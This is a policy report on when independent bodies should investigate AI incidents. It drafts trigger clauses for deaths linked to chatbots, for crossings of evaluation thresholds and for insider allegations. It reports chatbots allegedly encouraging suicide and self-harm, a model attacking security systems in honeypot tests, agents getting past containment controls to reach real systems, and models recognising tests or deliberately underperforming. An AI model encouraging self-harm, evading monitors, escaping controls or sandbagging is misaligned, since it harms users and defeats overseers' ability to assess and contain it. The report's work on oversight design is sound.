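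Some of these changes came out of investigations, which makes it hard to separate the causes. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Regulators then required airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device already existed and regulators already had the power to require it, but the crash and the inquiries that followed gave them a reason to act. The NTSB says that many safety features in aircraft, cars, trains and ships began as its recommendations. The agency has an obvious interest in saying so, but examples like the warning device make the claim credible.

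The record of private flying suggests that investigation by itself has a limited effect on safety. The NTSB must also investigate every accident involving a small private aircraft, and has done so for as long as it has investigated airline crashes. Yet private and other general aviation in the United States still has around one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown, many times the airline rate. Private pilots have less training, simpler aircraft and looser rules. Investigators can identify the same mistake year after year, but it is harder to get thousands of amateur pilots to stop making it than for a regulator to make a few dozen airlines change a procedure.

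The rule making investigation automatic also deserves less credit for aviation safety than investigation itself. Governments would surely investigate most major airline crashes even if the law made this optional, because the public would demand it. The rule makes more difference when an accident is small or when a government would rather not know the cause. No study can show how many lives the rule has saved in those cases, because no modern airline industry has operated without it. The most defensible conclusion is that automatic investigation contributed substantially to aviation safety because regulators could require every airline to act on what investigators learned.

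The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI. If an AI investigator modelled on the NTSB found a dangerous flaw in how several companies test their agents, it could publish the finding and recommend a fix. But for most such flaws, no regulator could order all of those companies to adopt the fix.

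## Defining a trigger for deaths linked to a model

Aviation law can define an accident mainly by its result because the aircraft's involvement is obvious. A death after conversations with a chatbot is just as easy to observe, but people outside the company may not know what the chatbot wrote, let alone whether it contributed to the death. A drafter has to decide how strong a link between the model and the death someone must show before an investigation opens. If a weak link is enough, investigators will spend their time on people who used a chatbot and died of something unrelated, but if the law requires a strong link, someone will have to show that the model contributed to the death before investigators can start looking into it.

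### Four possible links

| Link | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person used the product | An account, or an app on a phone | The company; relatives or police who have the phone | Covers deaths from any cause |
| The conversations discuss the act | The user's messages over the preceding months | The company; sometimes relatives or police | Includes cases in which the model responded well |
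| The model assisted or encouraged the act | The model's replies, read in context | The company; sometimes relatives or police | Careful readers may disagree |
| The model was a material cause | The conversations, medical and police records, and witnesses | The company, doctors, relatives and several authorities | Nobody can establish it without investigating |

Proving that someone who died had used the product is easy, but it is weak evidence that the model contributed, since so many users die of ordinary causes. Use alone can still justify a duty to keep records once someone reports a suspicious death, because storing one person's conversations costs very little.

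An investigation can properly examine whether a model was a material cause of a death, but material cause is a poor trigger for opening one because the evidence is scattered. Much of it is also confidential until someone has the power to demand it.

The other two links depend on the content of the conversations. A reviewer can usually check within a day or two whether a user talked about suicide or violence. Deciding whether the model encouraged the act takes longer, because a reply that looks callous on its own may follow twenty replies urging the user to get help. It therefore makes sense to open a short first inquiry if the user discussed the act, and to decide on a full investigation based on whether the model may have assisted or encouraged it.

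### What families allege and what courts have decided

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, discussed methods with him, offered to help him write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the complaint, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had broken its terms of use.

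Much of both accounts could be true, since a model can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous information in the next. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT assisted his suicide or caused his death, but neither disputes that he discussed suicide with it. A trigger based on such discussion would have applied without anyone having to resolve those disagreements.

The first prominent suit of this kind concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, eight months earlier. According to the complaint, he spoke in his last conversation of coming home to a character, and its replies urged him to come. A search of that conversation for the word "suicide" might find nothing, although he had raised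 the subject in earlier conversations. A trigger therefore has to cover veiled language and conversations from before the final day.

No court will now decide what part the app played in his death. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's published review of court records, describes how the case ended. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed without ruling on whether they were true. She allowed the app to count as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties then settled, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October 2026. At least three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. The court record does not include the terms of Garcia's settlement.

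Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held OpenAI, in the Raine case, or any other chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June and that eight more states sued on 14 October. None of the state suits that Moen reviewed had produced a ruling.

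Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its user data must deal with safety and privacy. A sale could pass the conversations of children who died to a buyer, so a duty to preserve them has to bind the new owner. Investigators also need the old version of the software. Kentucky alleges that in 2025 the app's characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi tried to reproduce this behaviour a year later, after the company had added safeguards, and failed (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). That failure does little to refute the allegation, because the product had changed.

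### Tumbler Ridge and the account OpenAI had banned

On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it already knew of her. In June 2025 an automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, and staff had reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for doing so. OpenAI says it would refer the same account to the police today under its revised procedure, according to The Logic.

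Those facts come from the company itself, but other claims remain allegations. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a complaint accusing OpenAI of building its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. British Columbia asserts in its own suit that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A second account stayed active after the ban, and Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested ways around safety restrictions. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, counted 37 suits in California by early September, seven from victims' families and 30 from students and staff.

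None of these suits has produced a finding about cause. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in early December a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the shooter's conversations with most redactions removed, rejecting the company's argument that federal communications privacy law protected them. The order came ten months after the deaths and concerned what the public may see. The judge did not rule on what ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

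A trigger based only on the model's replies would miss half of this case, because the families also complain about what the company did with a warning. A ban for violent content is an unusually good signal for a drafter to use, because it is a dated entry in the company's records that nobody has to interpret. The lack of a ban means much less. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages, so a rule that relied on flags alone would miss users nobody had reviewed yet.

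### How Europe reads "directly or indirectly"

The EU AI Act covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the phrase with a "but-for" test. An incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

The link may include another person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's influence on a user's own decision could count. The words "in its concrete form" also make the link easier to establish. If a model had explained a method to a suicidal user, the question would be whether this death would have happened in this way, not whether the person might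 have died later.

Two other passages would let a company argue that a death falls outside the definition. The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" of the system, though it includes misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case similarly attributed the death in part to misuse and unforeseeable use. But developers train their models to respond when a distressed teenager confides in them, so it is hard to call that use unexpected. The draft also describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. If a company designed a chatbot to be agreeable, and it agreed with a suicidal user, the company could say that nothing had malfunctioned. A drafter can avoid that dispute by basing the trigger on what the model wrote rather than on whether it was working properly.

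The guidance covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it would not directly govern reports about ChatGPT. Its test is also demanding for a first step, because a coroner might need months of evidence to conclude that someone "probably would not have died". The Act itself sets a lower threshold for deaths by requiring a company to report once it suspects a link, and suspicion is the better standard to copy.

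### Two rules that apply before anyone knows the cause

In England and Wales, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires a coroner who learns of a body in their area to investigate the death if they have reason to suspect that it was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody. A suspected suicide counts as an unnatural death, whatever led to it. The family cannot veto the investigation.

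The coroner must establish who died and when, where and how, and may not word the conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal guilt. The coroner can record that something contributed to the death only if it probably contributed more than minimally. This test is easier to satisfy than a but-for test when a person had many troubles at once. If the evidence suggests that others could die in the same way, the coroner must send a report to whoever could act. The recipient has 56 days to reply but does not have to change anything.

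A coroner has already applied this standard to software. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. In September 2022 the coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", which had contributed to her death more than minimally. The inquiry took almost five years, partly because it was difficult to get records from the platforms. Since 2025, when a coroner investigates a child's death, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has been able to order online services to keep data about the child. These orders apply only to services covered by the Online Safety Act, which does not cover every chatbot.

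A police force in England and Wales must refer a death in custody to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC). It must also refer a death after other contact with officers if there is an indication that the contact may have caused the death, "directly or indirectly", or contributed to it. The referral is due by the end of the following day. The IOPC then decides whether the death needs investigating and, if so, whether the investigation should be done by its own staff, police investigators under its direction, or the force alone.

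The wording resembles the EU's, but "may have" makes it much easier to satisfy. The organisation with most to lose still makes the first judgement, except after a death in custody, which the police force must refer without making that judgement. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to custody is an account that it had already restricted for violence or self-harm. The company knew of a danger and had some control over the person's access, so the law could require a referral whether or not the restriction was adequate.

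British Columbia also requires an inquest when someone dies in police detention, but one scheduled for July 2026 concerns a death reported in April 2022 (BC Coroners Service, 2026). The chief coroner had a choice about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and three weeks after it he ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Its date depends on when the coroners finish their own investigation (Mackin, 2026, *Coroner’s Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*). A compulsory inquest can be slower than a voluntary one, so a trigger should come with a deadline for the first inquiry.

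### A sample clause

The clause below combines the coroner's "reason to suspect" with the automatic treatment of custody deaths. "The investigator" means an independent public body.

1. This clause covers a suspected suicide by a user, a death that police suspect a user of causing by violence, and the death of a user who may have followed medical advice from a model.
2. A coroner, medical examiner, police force or treating doctor may notify the investigator of such a death. So may a close relative of the user or of anyone killed. A company that learns of such a death must notify the investigator within three days.
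3. On learning of the death, the company must preserve the user's conversations and account records, including those of any linked account, and staff decisions about them. It must also preserve the versions of the model and safeguards that the user encountered. These duties last until the investigator ends them, and they bind any later owner of the records.
4. The investigator must open a first inquiry, and finish it within 30 days, if there is reason to suspect that in the 12 months before the death:
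   - the user expressed a wish to die to the model, openly or in veiled terms;
   - the user discussed harming other people with the model;
   - the company restricted an account of the user's because of self-harm or violence; or
   - the model gave the user advice about a symptom, medicine or treatment that could bear on the death.
5. The investigator must open a full investigation if the first inquiry finds that the model may have assisted or encouraged the act or given dangerous medical advice, or that the company may have mishandled a warning. Nobody has to show that the model caused the death.
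6. The investigator must consult the families but does not need their consent to investigate. Publishing a user's words requires the consent of the next of kin, unless the user killed someone else and the passage is essential to the findings. No settlement may prevent a relative from giving evidence.
7. Investigators may read only what bears on the death and must conceal the identities of other people in the conversations. Nothing in this clause requires a company to monitor living users or report them to the police.

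The 12-month period is a compromise. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a death within hours of the conversation, while OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting. A shorter period would mean fewer inquiries but could exclude a killer whose most explicit conversations came early.

Investigating a medical death requires evidence from outside the company. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The conversation could show whether ChatGPT did this but not whether she followed the schedule, which pharmacy records and a blood test might show. The clause therefore lets doctors and coroners notify the investigator, and a first inquiry should start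 by asking them for test results before samples are thrown away.

Relatives have a say in publication but cannot veto it, because their interests can conflict. A user's parents may want privacy while a victim's parents want to know what happened. A family that has settled may also be pressed to stay quiet, and the Character.AI settlements show that a dispute can end without a public explanation.

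The most serious objection is privacy. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) warned after Tumbler Ridge that making chatbot companies answerable for reporting private conversations to the police would encourage corporate surveillance. His argument has less force after a death, and the last paragraph of the clause is meant to keep it that way. Some people may still be less frank with a chatbot if they know an official could one day read the conversation. A court partly addressed a similar worry in a copyright case brought by newspapers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), the judge made OpenAI hand over the logs with identifying details removed, under an order restricting their use. Removing names does little when everyone knows whose death is under investigation, but investigators' use of the logs could be restricted in a similar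 way.

### Applying the clause to two cases

Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone after he died. Under the clause, they could have notified the investigator in April 2025, four months before they sued. OpenAI would have had to keep the version of GPT-4o he had used, which matters because the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. His talk of suicide would have triggered a first inquiry, and the replies his parents describe would almost certainly have led to a full investigation.

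Investigators could then have read the whole record, not just the parts selected in the complaint and OpenAI's answer. They could have tested whether the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in general terms on the day the parents sued. They could also have asked what, if anything, happened after each of the 377 flags.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the June 2025 ban would have been enough to open a first inquiry as soon as police named the shooter, without anyone first having to read the conversations. The inquiry would have examined what the reviewers saw, how they applied the threshold for calling the police, and how the same person kept a second account. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account suggests that the company may have mishandled a warning, which is enough for a full investigation under the clause.

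The actual process was slower. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its practices and the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the documents in September. By 30 October, OpenAI was challenging the order in court.

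The clause would not remove that obstacle by itself. OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the lawsuits to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about cause is in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The argument is partly reasonable, because the doctors, teachers and police officers who knew the shooter are there. But OpenAI is based in California, and so are the records of the staff decisions that an investigator would most want to examine. Even if a Canadian statute opened the investigation on the first day, investigators could still be left waiting for those records unless California or the United States also required the company to hand them over.

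## Defining a trigger for evaluation threshold crossings

An evaluation threshold is a test result at which a developer's policy, or a law, treats a model as having a dangerous capability, such as serious hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. The company's own staff usually discover such a capability first, through tests they designed and ran, whereas relatives, doctors or police usually learn of a death before the company does. Anyone drafting a trigger based on a threshold has to decide who declares that a model has crossed it, and whether a crossing calls for an investigation at all.

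### How developers set their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be strong enough.

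OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, setting in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached a level. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. It then makes a "holistic judgment", so a high score alone does not settle whether the model has reached the level. The group also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

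Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow its industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It can still choose to pause, and on 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

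Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

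### Which crossings call for an investigation

A model usually becomes better at hacking because its developer trained it to be better at programming. In that case nothing has failed, and an investigator looking for the cause would find that the training had worked. It is more useful to ask whether the safeguards are adequate for the new ability. A scheduled safety review can answer that before release, much as regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a similar check during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

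Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report some dangerous capabilities, and a report is enough to start a review. An investigation makes sense if the company discovers after release that the model had already crossed a threshold, because its tests missed the crossing they were meant to detect.

If a company releases a model without the safeguards it had publicly promised, either someone decided to depart from that commitment or nobody noticed the departure. Both are organisational failures that deserve an independent investigation even if nobody was harmed, since the next model may be more dangerous.

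A model may also act against its developer's intentions during a test. This calls for an investigation if the test fails to contain the model's actions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. The tests were designed to reveal these attempts, and treating each one as an incident would discourage companies from running such tests. But if a model gets past a control that the company was relying on and reaches real systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, investigators should find out why.

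Companies can report such an escape only if they are monitoring for it. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's own monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

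### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra's results and the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused.

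OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that no model had done so before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, combined them to escape the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The model also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

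By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run (on 28 August) and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A trigger tied to the formal declaration would have started a review 25 days after the first warning and four days after the run resumed. If the trigger had been tied to the words "cannot rule out", the review would have started on 7 August, when it could still have influenced both decisions.

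The promise to "halt further development" is also hard to check. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work, which its framework allows once the company has specified adequate safeguards, but its announcements do not give a date by which it had specified them. An outside reviewer could have asked for that date, and about the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse when OpenAI tested whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to refuse 41%, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, but OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

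### Two disputes about broken promises

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and classified it as High for cybersecurity. Six days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that its framework required at that level. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, which draws on Fortune, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out long plans without human direction), which its tests had not found in the model. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

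In the framework's entry for High cybersecurity, the phrase appears in the description of the risk. The list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, without that condition. Another table requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, which could mean every High model or only those capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI is right that the text is ambiguous, but as its author, OpenAI is responsible for the ambiguity.

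An investigator could find out whether staff had adopted the narrow reading before the release or only after the complaint, which is impossible to tell from the text. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project complained again in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines three risk tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI was still developing an approach. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had since published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The company replied that it was confident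 it had complied with SB 53 and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, the danger that the July breach had made most prominent.

OpenAI may have assessed the models without publishing the tiers. A regulator could check by requesting the assessments, and would need to investigate only if they did not exist or OpenAI refused to provide them.

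### Why a score can mislead

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". No test can cover many such systems, so developers measure something narrower and infer the rest.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may do much better if they let it reason step by step, give it better software tools or allow it more attempts. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations omitted basic techniques of this kind. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A score can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen test material during training, so it built a new version from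 20 more recent flaws.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in late 2026 that this was making their behaviour harder to assess, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the limitations of the company's analysis. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous skills. Astra did not try to attack the security systems in OpenAI's honeypot tests, but that is much less reassuring if it recognised that it was being tested.

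These problems make it especially hard to show that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

### A score that straddles the threshold

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 46 of the 100 it is tested on. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 56%, a range that includes the 50% threshold.

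A trigger set at the estimate applies if the model solves 50 tasks or more, so this model would not be reviewed. A trigger set at the upper bound applies if the top of the range reaches 50%, which happens when the model solves 41 tasks or more. The table shows how often each trigger would give the wrong result.

| | Trigger at the estimate | Trigger at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the model that solved 46 tasks | No review | Review |
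| Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 55% | About 13% | About 0.2% |
| Chance of flagging a model whose true rate is 40% | About 3% | About 46% |

The upper bound is the better choice for opening a safety review, because an unnecessary review takes a few weeks of experts' time, while a missed crossing could lead to a dangerous model being sold. It would be a poor trigger for a full investigation, since nearly half of the models at 40% would trigger one. Using the upper bound also encourages thorough testing, because the range narrows as the number of tasks grows. If the model had solved 460 of 1,000 tasks, the top of the range would have been about 49%, and no review would have been necessary. With only 20 tasks, the margin for a model that solved half would be about plus or minus 22 points.

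The margin accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. If the model could have solved eight more tasks with better tools, its score should have been 54, and no statistical formula applied to the original result would reveal that. A rule therefore also needs to cover cases where experts suspect a crossing for reasons that don't appear in the score.

### A sample clause

The company's staff will normally learn of a crossing first, but they have reasons to delay declaring it. An outside body has less reason to delay but also has less information. The clause below makes a named company officer responsible for declaring a crossing and lets a public body declare one if the officer does not. "The authority" is a public body with staff who can test models, and "the investigator" is an independent public body, as in the clause on deaths.

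1. Each developer must name a senior officer who declares when a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's published framework.
2. The officer must make the declaration to the authority within three days of the company being unable to rule out a crossing. The company cannot rule one out if the upper end of the 95% range on a main test reaches the score set in advance, or if its own experts think a crossing is reasonably likely.
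3. The authority may declare a crossing itself, after hearing from the company, on the basis of its own tests or other people's evidence.
4. A declaration opens a safety review. Within 30 days the authority must publish its conclusion on whether the promised safeguards are in place and adequate. Until then the company may not release the model or start or resume a larger training run. If the authority misses the deadline, this restriction ends.
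5. A later model needs a new review only if it is markedly more capable or the company plans to use it in a riskier way.
6. The investigator must open an independent investigation if there is reason to believe that:
   - the company released a model, or used it widely inside the company, without a safeguard or assessment that its framework required;
   - a model had crossed a threshold before its release and the officer had not declared it; or
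   - a model in training or testing got past a control that the company was relying on and reached systems or data it had no permission to use.
7. If a framework is ambiguous, the stricter reading applies until the company publishes a change.
8. The company must keep the tested model, the prompts, tools and budgets, every score and the record of the decision for five years.

For Astra, a declaration on 7 August would have given the authority until 6 September to finish its review. OpenAI released the model in early September, so a review that finished on time would have delayed the release by a few days at most. The large training run would have waited up to nine days longer, which matters to a company racing its competitors. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the stricter reading would have applied and the investigator would have had to open a case.

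The officer works for the company and may come under pressure to wait for one more test. But if the officer gave in and let the company release a model that had already crossed the threshold, there would be grounds to investigate the decision to wait.

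## Defining a trigger for insider allegations

If a company officer delays declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, investigators will probably learn of the delay only if an employee tells them. Many serious events happen during training or a company's internal use of its models, where there are no customers or victims to report them. For example, a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 could have alerted a regulator eight weeks before the company told the public about the Hugging Face breach.

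Unlike a death or a test score, an allegation is only somebody's account of what happened, and anyone can make one. An engineer may have misread a log or seen an early draft of a decision that managers later reversed. Another may want revenge for a lost promotion, though a person with a grudge may also be right. If every allegation opened a full investigation, one angry employee could occupy a company for months, so a drafter has to specify how much support an allegation needs, who judges it and how quickly.

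### What federal agencies must do with an allegation

US federal employees can report wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. Under section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a danger to public safety or certain other abuses. If there is, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report within 60 days, unless the Special Counsel agrees to a longer period. If the Special Counsel does not pass the information on, the Special Counsel must tell the employee why.

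The U.S. Office of Special Counsel applies a demanding test. Its *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?* explains that staff interview the employee and look for a "significant probability" of wrongdoing, supported by documents or first-hand observation. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* records 2,535 new disclosures and 23 referrals to agency heads, fewer than one in 100. Three years earlier, there were 928 disclosures and 27 referrals. The extra disclosures may have been weak, but the pattern also fits an office that can handle only a couple of dozen referrals a year, however many people come forward. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, cites 27 referrals for 2025 rather than 23 and treats the low rate as a failure of oversight.

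The office cannot investigate disclosures itself, so each agency investigates its own conduct. Even so, agencies confirmed the allegations at least partly in 30 of the 47 cases with a recorded outcome in 2025, some of which began in earlier years. In one case, mine safety employees revealed that their agency had labelled active mines in US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it avoid its automatic legal duty to inspect them.

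The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, applies a lower test. Section 8(f) of its governing law, reproduced in OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*, lets employees request an inspection in a signed, written notice that explains their grounds. If OSHA finds "reasonable grounds" to believe there is an imminent danger or a violation that threatens physical harm, it must inspect as soon as practicable. If it finds none, it must tell the employees in writing. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* adds that inspections after formal complaints of serious hazards should normally begin within five working days, and that employees can ask for a review if OSHA refuses to inspect.

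Complaints that do not meet the criteria for an inspection usually lead to an inquiry. OSHA contacts the employer, asks for a reply within five working days and passes the answer to the person who complained. If the answer is inadequate, OSHA schedules an inspection. An inquiry takes fewer resources than an inspection, which lets the agency respond to many people. In its latest budget request, OSHA reports that it responded to 30,887 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, 99% of them on time, and conducted 24,162 investigations by phone or fax. A separate OSHA enforcement summary lists 6,664 inspections prompted by complaints.

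An AI investigator could not rely so heavily on the employer's reply. A factory that has replaced a missing guard rail can send a photograph, and the worker who complained can check the rail. It is much harder for one employee to verify a developer's assurance that a model no longer deceives its monitors.

Requiring written reasons also achieves little unless somebody checks them. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General (2023) sampled 30 cases that met OSHA's criteria for an inspection. In 11 of them, the files did not clearly explain why OSHA had not inspected. According to AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, the same audit found that OSHA had not interviewed the complainant in half of the 100 cases examined.

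The NRC, the nuclear regulator, sets the lowest threshold. According to slides from the Organization of Agreement States, a group of state radiation regulators, the NRC treats any unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates as an allegation, even if the claim does not describe a possible violation. A review board then decides how to respond. It can, for example, inspect the site, ask the company for information or refer suspected wrongdoing to the NRC's own investigators. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) requires an immediate response to an overriding safety issue. For allegations in general, the NRC aims to finish within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

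The NRC also learns from the number of allegations. Workers who distrust their managers may go to the regulator instead, so a cluster from one plant can be a warning even if most of the claims prove unfounded. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* describes how such clusters led staff to look more closely at two plants in 2024. At one of them, Saint Lucie in Florida, the NRC confirmed that the operations department had a "chilled" environment, in which workers felt discouraged from raising concerns. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI investigator could learn a good deal from five vague complaints about the same company in a few months.

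| | Office of Special Counsel | OSHA | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Substantial likelihood of wrongdoing | Signed complaint with reasonable grounds | Any claim of impropriety or inadequacy |
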